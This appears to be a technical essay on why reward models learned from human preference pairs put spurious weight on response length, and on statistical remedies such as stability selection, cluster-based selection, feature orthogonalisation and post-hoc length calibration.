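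In a footnote, Moya and colleagues define "generically" as outside a set of problems with measure zero, meaning that someone picking $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ at random would almost never land in it. But $\mu$ isn't free to take any value if annotators judge on quality alone. Take a pair in random order, with feature differences $D_c$ and $D_s$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ for which response won. If $y$ depends only on $D_c$ and the differences are normally distributed, the average of $D_s$ for a given $D_c$ is $\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}D_c$. Therefore

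$$\mu_s = \mathbb{E}[y D_s] = \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[y D_c] = \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\mu_c$$

The exceptional case is therefore the usual one when annotators ignore length and the features fully measure quality. This holds however noisy the labels are. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and score gaps are small, as the theorem assumes, it also holds to a close approximation when the differences are not normally distributed.

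Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, reach the same conclusion for ordinary regression. When labels depend only on fully observed core features, regression without a penalty learns no spurious correlation on average, but adding a ridge penalty introduces one. They prove that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where the spurious correlation is positive and still rises with the penalty. A developer who tunes a ridge penalty for held-out accuracy should therefore expect some weight on length.

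There are exceptions. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate response, which is exactly 50 words longer no matter how much more accurate it is. Length then predicts every label, and Moya and colleagues' solution puts all the weight on length and none on accuracy. The labels depend only on accuracy, but the length difference is not normally distributed, and labels without noise don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

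*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) interprets its theorem more broadly, saying that training makes an AI care about every feature that correlates with true value in the training data. The paper says this holds when data is unlimited, labels never point the wrong way, and causal and spurious features aren't perfectly correlated. The normal case above meets these conditions, yet the spurious weight is zero. The theorem is correct if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ can take any values, but it doesn't show that correlation with quality is enough for a feature to get nonzero weight.

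### Where the spurious weights in the experiments came from

Moya and colleagues find large spurious weights in their experiments. According to their appendices, most of the set-ups for generating the data include something besides a correlation between the spurious features and quality.

| Experiment | How they generated the data | Likely source of the spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, main preference data | Labels depend on causal and spurious features | Annotators reward the proxy (cause A) |
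| Linear model, no annotator | Average differences set directly | The chosen averages |
| Linear model, causal labels | Labels depend only on causal features, which correlate with spurious ones | None expected with enough data and training |
| Neural network | Causal features are noisy measures of quality, with a much cleaner shortcut | Poorly measured quality (cause C) |
| Hotel recommendations | Spurious attributes calculated from each hotel's true value | Near-perfect summaries of quality, as in cause C |
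| Small reward-model example | One causal and one spurious feature always change together | Perfect correlation |

The linear model with causal labels directly tests whether correlation alone is enough. During training, the spurious weights rose past the predicted level, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score gaps growing too large for the straight-line approximation. The weights may also have still been falling toward zero. The first training step gives length a weight because chosen responses are longer, and this weight should shrink only as the model learns to use quality. If so, stopping early would leave some weight on length, much as a ridge penalty does.

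In the neural-network experiment, each causal feature measures quality with an error of standard deviation 1, while the shortcut measures six times quality with an error of standard deviation 0.15. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, which is what cause C predicts.

In the hotel experiment, a small Llama model chose between two described hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined each hotel's value. In the training data, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size tracked that value with a strength of 0.99. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when these correlations were kept, 74% when they were removed and 64% when they were reversed. The model could read the relevant features but had to learn how to combine them, whereas one irrelevant detail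 was almost enough to identify the better hotel.

The small reward-model example breaks the condition, listed by Thornley and colleagues, that no causal and spurious features correlate perfectly.

Spurious weights may still be common in practice, since annotators often do reward length and grades of quality are noisy.

### The error that more data does not reduce

If the spurious weight would stay non-zero even with unlimited data, it can cause errors that more data won't fix. Moya and colleagues split the estimator's shortfall on new data into two parts. The estimation part comes from the finite sample and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small effect of the penalty. The shift part is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new data, and it does not depend on $n$.

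If the causal features keep the same averages, the average log-probability that the model gives to preferred responses changes by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{\text{new}} - \mu_s^{\text{train}}\big)$$

Suppose annotators reward length, so that chosen responses in the earlier accuracy example are 0.34 units longer than rejected ones instead of 0.24. The weight on length is then 0.31. If preferred responses in the new data are no longer than rejected ones, the average log-probability falls by about 0.05. If they are 0.34 units shorter, it falls by about 0.11. If the averages are the same in the new data, the weight on length causes no loss by this measure.

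As data accumulate and the developer lowers $\lambda$, the weight on length falls towards zero under cause B but settles at a non-zero value under A or C. New kinds of data can still help, such as tie training, in which the developer adds pairs of equally good responses with random labels.

Under A, whether the weight on length counts as an error depends on whose preferences define success. If the new labels come from annotators who also like long answers, an estimator that rewards length predicts those labels well. The theorem compares the estimator with preferences in the new data, not with what the developer thinks annotators should prefer.

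### Telling cause A from cause C

If length keeps a clear weight in a fit with plenty of data and no penalty, the likely cause is that quality is poorly measured or that annotators reward length itself. Scoring paired edits with the reward model can't separate these causes, because it will reward padding in either case. To tell them apart, the developer has to show the edited pairs to annotators.

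**Paired edits judged by annotators.** Someone lengthens a response without changing what it tells the reader, and annotators choose between the two versions. As with the two Canberra answers, a clear majority for the longer one points to A. If the annotators' own weight on length is 0.3, a version one standard deviation longer wins 57% of the time, and detecting this reliably takes about 350 independent judgements. A version two standard deviations longer wins 65% of the time, which takes only about 90 judgements to detect. But padding can make an answer worse to read, and annotators' dislike of it could hide a bias towards length. Shortening long answers as well gives a useful comparison.

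**Re-annotation with length controlled.** Someone rewrites both responses in a sample of existing pairs to about the same length, keeping their content, and annotators label them again. The developer then fits the new labels using the original length differences. Under A, the weight on length should fall to about zero, because annotators can no longer see the difference they used to reward. Under C, the weight should remain, because the original lengths still carry information about quality that the grades lack. The test works only if the rewriting preserves quality, including the extra detail that made a long answer better.

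Averaging several independent grades measures quality more reliably. The table continues the example with a correlation of 0.8 and shows the weights without a penalty. In the last column, annotators also reward length directly with a weight of 0.2.

| Grades averaged | Reliability | Weight on grade | Weight on length, C only | Weight on length, C and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
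| 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |

Under C alone, the weight on length approaches zero as the grades improve, while under A it levels off at the weight the annotators themselves give to length. But shared errors can make C look like A. If half of the error variance is common to every grading, as it might be when one language model grades the same response repeatedly, the weight on length never falls below 0.47. The grades should therefore come from different people or models. For questions with checkable answers, the developer can replace the accuracy grade with a direct check.

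## Stability selection

Stability selection refits a sparse reward model's lasso on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the features it selects repeatedly. It is good at removing features that were selected because of chance correlations in one sample. But length is usually selected because it correlates with quality, so the lasso tends to select it in almost every refit.

### The procedure

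Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, introduced the method for any procedure that selects features. With the lasso and preference pairs, it works like this:

1. Standardise the feature differences and decide how many features, $q$, each run may select.
2. Draw a random half of the preference pairs.
3. Fit the lasso to that half, lowering $\lambda$ until $q$ features have entered. Alternatively, keep $\lambda$ fixed and let $q$ be the average number it selects.
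4. Repeat for about 100 halves and record the share of them in which the lasso selects each feature. This is the feature's selection proportion.
5. Keep every feature whose selection proportion is at least a threshold $\tau$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Stability selection outputs a list of features without weights, so the developer then fits an ordinary logistic regression on those features. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, changed the subsampling step. They split the data into two halves with no shared observations, run the lasso on each, and repeat this for 50 random splits. If a dataset has several preference pairs for the same prompt, it makes sense to keep them in the same half, because the theory assumes independent observations.

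Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that stability selection takes three to five and a half times as much computation as tenfold cross-validation, the usual way to choose $\lambda$. They tested the method on data about vitamin production in bacteria, with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so that the shuffled genes could be related to the outcome only by chance. The lasso with a cross-validated $\lambda$ selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six real genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones. The same kind of chance correlations arise when a lasso is fitted to 2,048 activations and 800 preference pairs.

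### The bound on false selections

Stability selection also comes with a limit on errors. If $V$ is the number of irrelevant features that pass the threshold and $d$ is the total number of features, Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, under two assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\tau - 1)\,d}$$

With 200 features, 10 selected per run and a threshold of 0.75, the bound on the expected number of irrelevant features that pass is $100/(0.5 \times 200) = 1$.

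For the proof, let $f$ be the probability that the lasso selects a given feature on one half of the data. Two halves with no observations in common are independent, so the lasso selects the feature on both with probability $f^2$. For the feature to reach a selection proportion of $\tau$, the lasso must select it on both halves in at least a fraction $2\tau - 1$ of the splits. The average fraction is $f^2$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of reaching $2\tau - 1$ is at most $f^2/(2\tau - 1)$.

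The two assumptions are that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change their chances of selection. Together they imply that $f \le q/d$ for each irrelevant feature. Summing over the irrelevant features, of which there are at most $d$, gives the bound.

### Why the bound does not cover length

Length is not exchangeable with the other irrelevant features. In the example with 200 features, exchangeability implies that the lasso selects each irrelevant feature on at most 5% of halves, but the lasso may select a surface proxy that correlates strongly with quality on nearly all halves. For a single feature and $\tau = 0.75$, the limit $f^2/(2\tau-1)$ is 0.005 when $f = 0.05$ but 0.5 when $f = 0.5$. It reaches 1 at $f = 0.71$, and from there on it no longer constrains the probability that stability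 selection keeps the feature.

Shah and Samworth removed both assumptions, but their theorem covers only features that the lasso selects on a single half of the data with probability at most $\theta$. It limits the expected number of these features that pass the threshold $\tau$ to $\theta/(2\tau-1)$ times the expected number that a single run selects. With 1,000 features, 50 selected per run, $\theta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.6$, stability selection keeps on average at most a quarter as many of these rarely selected features as one run does. They recommend $\theta = q/d$, which treats features with a below-average chance of selection as irrelevant. If the lasso selects length on 90% of halves, the theorem does not cover it, and keeping it does not count as an error. Shah and Samworth also prove tighter bounds under assumptions about the shape of the distribution of selection proportions. One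 of these lowers the limit of 1 in the earlier example to about 0.51, but it still covers only the rarely selected features.

This can go badly wrong in the earlier three-attribute example, where length has a correlation of 0.4 with each of accuracy, completeness and clarity. Suppose there are 13 features, the other nine are unrelated to anything, and there are 3,200 pairs whose labels contain noise with variance 1. The developer sets $q = 2$ to keep the bound below 1 at $\tau = 0.75$, which gives 0.62.

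On a half of 1,600 pairs, length enters first more than 99.9% of the time. The three attributes are tied for second place, so each enters second on a third of halves on average. At most one of them can reach a selection proportion of 0.75, and often none will, so the final list is length alone or length and one attribute. Length is a false selection, and one false selection already exceeds the bound. Raising $q$ to 4 lets all three attributes in, but length is still selected. More data would only bring its selection proportion closer to 1.

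Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, measured how often stability selection keeps an irrelevant feature that violates the irrepresentable condition. They simulated datasets with 1,000 features, five of them relevant, and added one irrelevant feature with a value of 1.125 on the condition, which requires a value below 1. Stability selection kept this feature in 16.5% of datasets with 100 observations, 69.5% with 200 and 73% with 400. With five such features and 400 observations, it kept at least one in 98.5% of datasets.

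Stability selection exceeded the bound in 21 of the 240 settings tested. In one case with 200 observations, the lasso selected the irrelevant feature on 61% of halves, and therefore on both halves of a split about 37% of the time. This accounts for nearly all the false selections in that case.

### Randomising the penalty

Drawing random halves changes which pairs the lasso is fitted to but leaves the correlations between features roughly the same. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore propose varying the penalty as well. In each run, their randomised lasso multiplies the penalty on each feature by a random number between 1 and $1/\alpha$. They recommend an $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8.

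They tested the randomised lasso on nearly the same example as in cause B, with two relevant features and an irrelevant third that correlated with both. When that correlation exceeded 0.5, the ordinary lasso always included the third feature. The randomised lasso selected the two relevant features almost every time and included the third much less often than the ordinary lasso did.

The reason is that length stays out of the model only if its penalty is high enough relative to the others, which random penalties sometimes achieve. Suppose each run in the three-attribute example multiplies each penalty by either 1 or 5, with equal probability. With plenty of data and a small $\lambda$, length stays out if its multiplier is at least 0.4 times the sum of the attributes' multipliers. This happens when length's multiplier is 5 and at least one attribute's is 1, which is 7 runs in 16. Length then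 has a selection proportion of 0.56 and each attribute has a proportion of 1, so a threshold of 0.75 keeps the attributes and excludes length.

At $\lambda = 1$, where the ordinary lasso keeps only length, the randomised lasso selects length in half the runs and no feature passes the threshold. An empty list is better for a developer than a reward for length, because the failure is obvious. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove more generally that the randomised lasso with a high enough threshold keeps out irrelevant features for any sufficiently large $\lambda$, provided no moderately small set of features is close to collinear. This holds even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The method can still miss attributes with small true weights.

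If the developer knows which feature is length, raising its penalty directly is simpler and more reliable than randomising. Randomising is more useful when the features are unnamed activations and nobody knows which ones are proxies.

Nouraie and colleagues instead added random noise to the features before each fit. On average this acts like a ridge penalty, and they found that a ridge penalty without the noise worked as well or better. In the simulations with one irrelevant proxy and 400 observations, stability selection with the lasso kept the proxy in 73% of datasets. Adding a fixed ridge penalty to the lasso cut this to 2% and raised the share of datasets in which stability selection found exactly the right features from 26.5% to 79.5%.

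This remedy probably won't work for length. Let $A$ be the irrepresentable condition's value for a proxy and $B$ the covariance between the proxy and the true reward. Nouraie and colleagues show that, when the relevant attributes are uncorrelated, a ridge penalty of weight $\nu^2$ changes the condition's value to

$$\frac{A + \nu^2 B/\lambda}{1 + \nu^2}$$

In their simulations, $B$ was −0.1 because the proxy's links with attributes of opposite signs nearly cancelled out, so the ridge penalty lowered the value. In the three-attribute example, $A$ and $B$ are both 1.2, and the value rises from 1.2 to 1.8 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\nu^2 = 1$. No ridge penalty can help when a proxy's covariance with the reward exceeds $\lambda$, and length's covariance exceeds every $\lambda$ low enough to keep the attributes.

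### Vote splitting

Stability selection can also drop quality when the feature list includes too many measures of it. If two features are near-duplicates, the second adds little to the fit once the lasso has selected the first. Small differences between halves of the data determine which one the lasso selects, so neither reaches a high selection proportion. Shah and Samworth described this as vote splitting.

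Faletto and Bien proved in a simple case that stability selection can rank an observed feature above every measure of a more important hidden variable. The outcome depends on the hidden variable, with a weight slightly above 1, and the observed feature, with a weight of 1. The data contain two equally good measures of the hidden variable, each with a little independent noise. As the sample grows and the noise shrinks, one of the two measures almost always enters the model first, followed by the observed feature. Each measure enters first about half the time. If every run keeps two features, the selection proportions therefore approach 0.5 for each measure and 1 for the observed feature.

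The theorem holds only for a narrow range of weights, and its error term shrinks slowly, in proportion to $(\log n)^{3/2}/n^{1/4}$. At ordinary sample sizes it explains the mechanism but doesn't guarantee the numbers, so Faletto and Bien also ran simulations. Each dataset had 200 observations and 100 features. Ten features were proxies, each correlated at 0.9 with a hidden variable of weight 1.5, ten had smaller weights of their own, and 80 were irrelevant.

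In the example dataset, the proxies had lower selection proportions than many of the weaker features, although any one proxy would have predicted better than any feature that wasn't a proxy. Over 1,000 datasets, stability selection tended to leave out all ten proxies, and it predicted worse than the plain lasso at most model sizes. It was also the most consistent method at most sizes, because it kept leaving the proxies out.

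Stability selection can keep length and drop accuracy in a reward model. Suppose five language models give nearly identical grades for accuracy, and a sixth feature counts words. Annotators care most about accuracy but also give length a small weight. If each run selects two features, one of the five grades enters first and length enters second. Each grade is then selected in a proportion of about 0.2 of the runs, and length in all of them, so a threshold of 0.75 keeps only length.

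Selections of length can also be split among similar features. If the feature list includes counts of words, characters and tokens, each may be selected in about a third of the runs. The final list then appears free of length bias even though every run selected some measure of length. Whether length or accuracy stays in the final list can depend on how many versions of each the developer happened to include.

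### Counting votes by cluster

Faletto and Bien's remedy is cluster stability selection, in which the developer first sorts similar features into clusters. A cluster's selection proportion is the share of halves on which the lasso selects at least one of its members. In the example above, the accuracy cluster has a proportion of about 1, so accuracy passes the threshold along with length.

The members of a cluster that passes are then averaged into a single feature. Faletto and Bien offer three ways to weight them:

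- A simple average gives every member the same weight.
- A weighted average makes each member's weight proportional to its own selection proportion.
- The sparse version uses only the member with the highest selection proportion, or averages the leaders if there is a tie.

When the members of a cluster are noisy measures of one hidden variable, the best weight for each is inversely proportional to the variance of its noise, so a simple average is best if all are equally noisy. In simulations with five good proxies and ten poor ones, the weighted average predicted best. It also did best on real data about flowering times in 1,058 *Arabidopsis thaliana* plants, with 1,000 genetic markers as features. The bounds on rarely selected features also apply to rarely selected clusters.

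For reward models, averaging several accuracy grades also lowers the weight on length, as in the earlier noisy-quality example.

### When length joins the quality cluster

Cluster stability selection assumes that all the features in a cluster measure the same thing. Faletto and Bien designed it for prediction, where any close proxy for the hidden variable is useful. If length is in the accuracy cluster, the method treats it as another measure of accuracy.

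This can easily happen if software forms the clusters. In the plant data, Faletto and Bien grouped markers linked by correlations above 0.5. In the noisy-quality example, the accuracy grade and word count have a correlation of 0.57, so the same rule would group them. The table shows the result when the five accuracy grades each have a selection proportion of 0.2 and word count has a selection proportion of 1.

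| Weighting | Weight on each accuracy grade | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Weighted average | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sparse | 0 | 1 |

The cluster has a selection proportion of 1 in all three cases, so a developer who has named it "accuracy" would see a perfect score for accuracy. In the sparse version, the feature behind that name is only a word count. In the weighted average, length has as much weight as all five grades combined, because selections are divided among the grades, which lowers their proportions but not length's.

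The theoretically best weights would not solve this. In the noisy-quality example, where length is the less noisy measure, the best weights for prediction are 0.64 on length (rescaled to match quality) and 0.36 on the grade, but they stop being the best once a policy learns to pad its answers.

The members also need a common scale, since otherwise a word count would dominate the average.

### Comparing subspaces instead of features

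Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, developed a method that needs no clusters. They argue that counting shared features is the wrong way to compare two models. In a breast cancer dataset, the genes in one pair have a correlation of 0.974 and those in another pair 0.994. A model that uses one gene from each pair shares no features with a model that uses the other two, yet the two models make nearly the same predictions.

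They therefore compare the subspaces that the features span, meaning all the predictions that a linear model could make from them. For two sets of features $S_1$ and $S_2$, the similarity is

$$\operatorname{trace}(P_{S_1}P_{S_2})$$

where $P_S$ is the matrix that projects data onto the subspace for $S$. If all features are uncorrelated, this is simply the number of features the sets share. For one feature in each set, it is their squared correlation. If the two pairs of genes are unrelated to each other, the two models have a similarity of $0.974^2 + 0.994^2 = 1.94$ out of a possible 2.

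A feature's stability is then its average similarity to the sets selected on the random halves, where similarity is the share of the feature's variation that the set can predict. The five accuracy grades would all score close to 1, because whichever one a run selects can predict the other four. The algorithm then searches for sets of features that are stable together and returns several interchangeable models.

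In one synthetic example with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection chose no features and had a test error of 17.38. Cluster stability selection chose eight features and had an error of 9.20, while the subspace method chose twelve and had an error of 0.32.

The same measure can also rate surface proxies as stable. If length has a correlation of 0.9 with accuracy and every run selects a grade that measures accuracy almost exactly, length has a stability of about 0.81 even if no run selects length. Zhang and colleagues intend this, and in their synthetic example they group the true causes with the features that correlate with them and separate both from noise.

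Returning several models could still help developers. If length and accuracy are nearly interchangeable in the preference pairs, the method may return one model with length and another with accuracy. A person would choose the one with accuracy, a choice that can't be made from the data alone. Ordinary stability selection returns a single list of features, so developers don't see that there is a choice.

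### Choosing clusters, the threshold and λ

**Clusters.** Developers should group features by what they measure, regardless of how they correlate. Several grades of accuracy belong together, and so do counts of words, characters and tokens. Length and accuracy belong in separate clusters even if their correlation is 0.9. Length may still pass the threshold, but it will have its own line in the results, so someone can notice it and decide what to do. Grouping features this way requires named attributes.

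**Threshold.** Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results vary little for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. The bound requires a threshold above 0.5. With the randomised lasso, 0.75 or higher is safer, since length was selected in 56% of runs in the example above. About 100 runs are enough in most situations, according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014). With 100 runs, the standard error of a proportion near 0.75 is about 0.04.

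**Number of features per run.** The table gives the largest $q$ that keeps the bound at or below one false selection.

| Features | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 3 |
| 200 | 10 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 40 |

The selection proportions add up to $q$, so at most $q/\tau$ features can pass the threshold $\tau$. With 13 named features and a threshold of 0.75, at most two can pass. If people care about three or more attributes, the developer has to give up either the error bound or some of the attributes. Giving up the bound is usually better, since it doesn't cover length anyway and a small $q$ made length the only feature selected in the three-attribute example.

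**Penalty level.** Developers who prefer a fixed $\lambda$ can use a rule from *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (Nouraie and Muller, 2024). The rule takes the smallest $\lambda$ for which an index of overall stability exceeds 0.75. The index is 1 if every run selects the same features and around 0 if runs select at random. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (Nouraie, Smith and Muller, 2025) uses the rule in a version of stability selection that first makes the features uncorrelated.

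Taking the smallest such $\lambda$ matters because a developer who looked only for the most stable $\lambda$ could choose one that selects length alone. In the three-attribute example with plenty of data, every run selects only length for $\lambda$ between 0.867 and 1.2, so the index is a perfect 1. At lower values, the runs select all three attributes.

### Which causes it can address

None of these papers tests stability selection on a reward model or on preference pairs. The closest case is probably Shah and Samworth's analysis, which applied it to lasso-penalised logistic regression. Pairwise reward models use the same logistic loss. The data were 40 samples of colon tumours and 22 of normal tissue, with 1,908 genes as features. Stability selection chose five genes, which separated the two groups quite well. Nobody knows for certain which genes are relevant, so the example can't show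 whether any of the five was only a proxy.

Under cause A, annotators reward length, so length helps predict the labels in every half of the data. Stability selection keeps length, with or without random penalties, if their preference for it is strong enough to detect.

Under cause B, the ordinary version fails for the reasons given above, but the randomised lasso can work. Refitting the selected features without a penalty also removed length in the three-attribute example, and it takes one extra fit instead of 100. However, the randomised lasso doesn't require the developer to know how many features are relevant.

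Under cause C, length carries information that has been lost from the grades, both in the full data and in each half. Clustering several accuracy grades recovers some of this information because it averages them, and a developer could get the same improvement by averaging the grades before fitting anything.

Stability selection is most useful for checking a fourth possibility, that length has a weight only because of chance correlations in a small dataset. If length has a low selection proportion and the quality attributes have high ones, chance is a likely explanation, provided the feature list has only one measure of length. If length's proportion is close to 1, collecting more pairs of the same kind is unlikely to remove it from the selected features.

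## Removing the correlation between proxy and quality

Stability selection doesn't remove the correlation between length and quality, so it usually selects length. Developers can try to remove the correlation by transforming the features before fitting the reward model or by correcting its scores afterwards. Either way, they have to decide how to treat the variation that length and quality share, because the data alone don't determine the right choice.

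### Which feature gets the shared variation

To orthogonalise length against a quality grade, a developer regresses the length differences on the grade differences and keeps only the residual, which is uncorrelated with the grade.

In the noisy-quality example, the grade has a correlation of 0.71 with reward, length has a correlation of 0.80 with reward, and the two have a correlation of 0.57 with each other. If $r_L$ and $r_G$ are the correlations of length and grade with reward and $c$ is their correlation with each other, the residual of length has a correlation with reward of

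$$\frac{r_L - c\,r_G}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

This is 0.49. Swapping the roles, the residual of the grade has a correlation of 0.31.

| Feature kept whole | Grade's correlation with reward | Length's correlation with reward | λ at which the lasso keeps only the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| Length | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.31 to 0.80 |

Together the two features explain 74% of the variation in reward, regardless of their order. About 40 percentage points of that are shared and are credited to whichever feature comes first. Putting the grade first means choosing to count the shared variation as quality.

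Without a penalty, orthogonalising the two features doesn't change the scores, because the transformed features give the same predictions as the original ones. The scores change only when a penalty shrinks or removes the residual of length. If the penalty removes it completely, the model becomes a regression on the grade alone, which the developer could have fitted by leaving length off the feature list.

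If annotators reward length itself (cause A), a better option is to fit all the features, including length, without a penalty and then set length's weight to zero for scoring. Suppose annotators give accuracy and clarity a weight of 1 each and length a weight of 0.5, and length has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy and none with clarity. Leaving length out of the fit gives accuracy a weight of 1.3, because that weight then includes part of the annotators' preference for length. Fitting all three features first keeps accuracy and clarity at their correct weight of 1. This method requires named features and good measures of quality.

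### Ranking features before orthogonalising them

With many features, nobody can choose the order by hand. In *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, Nouraie and colleagues automatically rank the features by how well they predict the outcome, using a method related to ridge regression. They then go down the list, remove from each feature whatever the earlier ones can predict (the Gram–Schmidt procedure), and run stability selection on the results.

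The transformed features provably meet the irrepresentable condition if no feature is an exact combination of the others and the ranking places every relevant feature before the irrelevant ones that correlate with it. The second requirement assumes that much of the problem is already solved, because the ranking must put quality ahead of length.

For cause B, the ranking may well get the order right. In the three-attribute example, where length correlates at 0.4 with each of accuracy, completeness and clarity, ridge regression with plenty of data gives length the smallest weight of the four unless the ridge penalty is very large. But with so few features, the developer could use that regression with a cutoff and skip the other steps. For cause C, the ranking gets the order wrong. In the noisy-quality example, ridge regression ranks length above the grade at every penalty, so the method would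 keep length whole and cut the grade to 0.31.

Feature selections can be stable even when the features are orthogonalised in a bad order. Nouraie and colleagues simulated 500 features in five correlated groups, with one relevant feature placed last in each group. When they skipped the ranking step, orthogonalising still made the selections more consistent, but their accuracy score, which combines precision and recall, was zero at every threshold.

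### Removing common factors

Correlations among thousands of activations may come from a few influences that affect nearly all of them, such as how much the response says. Fan, Ke and Wang (2016), in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, split each feature into a part driven by such common factors and a remainder:

$$x = Bf + u$$

The method estimates the factors $f$ with principal components, the directions along which the features vary most. It then fits the lasso to the remainders $u$ and the factors together, penalising only the weights on the remainders. It also covers logistic regression. The weights on $u$ estimate the same quantities as the weights on the original features, so a developer can apply them to the original features and discard the weights on the factors.

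The gain can be large when every feature shares one factor. Suppose 10 features matter and every pair of features has a correlation of 0.8. The irrepresentable condition then has a value of 0.976, which barely passes. Removing the common factor leaves uncorrelated remainders and reduces the value to zero.

The method requires factors that affect a substantial share of a large feature list, and remainders that are only weakly correlated. A handful of named attributes may not meet these requirements. In the three-attribute example, the first principal component mixes length with the three attributes. Removing it makes the remainder of length an exact combination of the attributes' remainders, and the condition's value rises from 1.2 to 1.73. The lasso can then reproduce the correct scores with a smaller penalty by using a negative weight on length than by using weights on the three attributes.

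Using the factors for scoring also carries a risk. Their weights have no penalty, so if the main factor is mostly length, the reward model will give higher scores to longer responses through that factor, even when no length feature appears in the support.

### Penalising features that others can predict

Xue and Qu (2017), in *Variable Selection for Highly Correlated Predictors*, leave the features alone and change the penalty. Let $R_j^2$ be the share of feature $j$'s variation that all the other features can predict. Their method, SPAC-Lasso, penalises each weight after scaling it by the feature's unshared variation and adjusting for the size of the rescaled features. In terms of the original weights, the penalty becomes

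$$\lambda \sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{\sqrt{1-R_j^2}}$$

A feature that largely repeats the others therefore receives a larger penalty. Length ($L$) stays out only if its value on the irrepresentable condition is below 1 after each attribute $k$'s contribution is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-R_L^2}\,/\sqrt{1-R_k^2}$.

In the three-attribute example, the other features predict 48% of the variation in length but only 24% of the variation in each attribute. The penalty on length is then 1.21 times as large as the penalty on each attribute, and the condition's value falls from 1.2 to 0.99. In the two-attribute example of cause B, the value falls from 1.2 to 0.96. Both values pass, and the developer doesn't have to identify the proxy. But the margins are small, so real data could easily reverse the result.

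The method does nothing in the noisy-quality example, because length and the grade predict each other equally well and so get the same penalty. It can also backfire when the list contains near-duplicate measures of quality. If two accuracy grades have a correlation of 0.95, each gets a penalty at least 3.2 times the ordinary one. A developer should average such grades before fitting.

### Calibrating scores by length

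Correcting the scores after fitting is the only option for someone who uses a reward model they can't retrain. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per character. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate the amount from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, then proceed as follows:

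1. Collect the scores and lengths of a large set of responses.
2. For each response, take the responses closest to it in length and fit a line predicting score from length, with the nearest ones counting most.
3. Reduce the influence of responses that lie far from the fitted line, and repeat the fit.
4. Subtract the predicted score from the actual score.

The method lets the bias follow any smooth curve, so it can handle a reward that rises with length and then flattens. It needs no preference labels, and it calibrated 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points.

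Shinoda and colleagues tested the same calibration on RM-Bench, where the better response has the more attractive style on easy pairs and the less attractive style on hard ones. They used GRM and a larger model called FsfairX, and compared the calibration against a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
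| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on easy and hard pairs. Calibration brings GRM close to that but overcorrects FsfairX, which switches from favouring the attractive style to favouring the plain one while its overall score stays the same. The overall score therefore doesn't reveal the original bias or its reversal, so tests of a correction should include the gap between easy and hard pairs.

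The overcorrection may occur because the regression pools all prompts, so the fitted curve includes differences between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before the regression would remove these differences.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct the activations from which the reward model computes its score. They take pairs of correct answers to the same mathematics question, one concise and one padded, and average the model's final-layer activations separately for the concise and padded answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. For each new response with activations $h$, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $p$.

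The last layer of a reward model is linear, so with weights $w$ the corrected score is

$$w\cdot\big(h-(p\cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

The correction therefore changes the weights once, so that moving along $p$ no longer affects the score. Applying it to a sparse reward estimator on raw activations would usually make the weights dense, because $p$ is generally non-zero in every coordinate.

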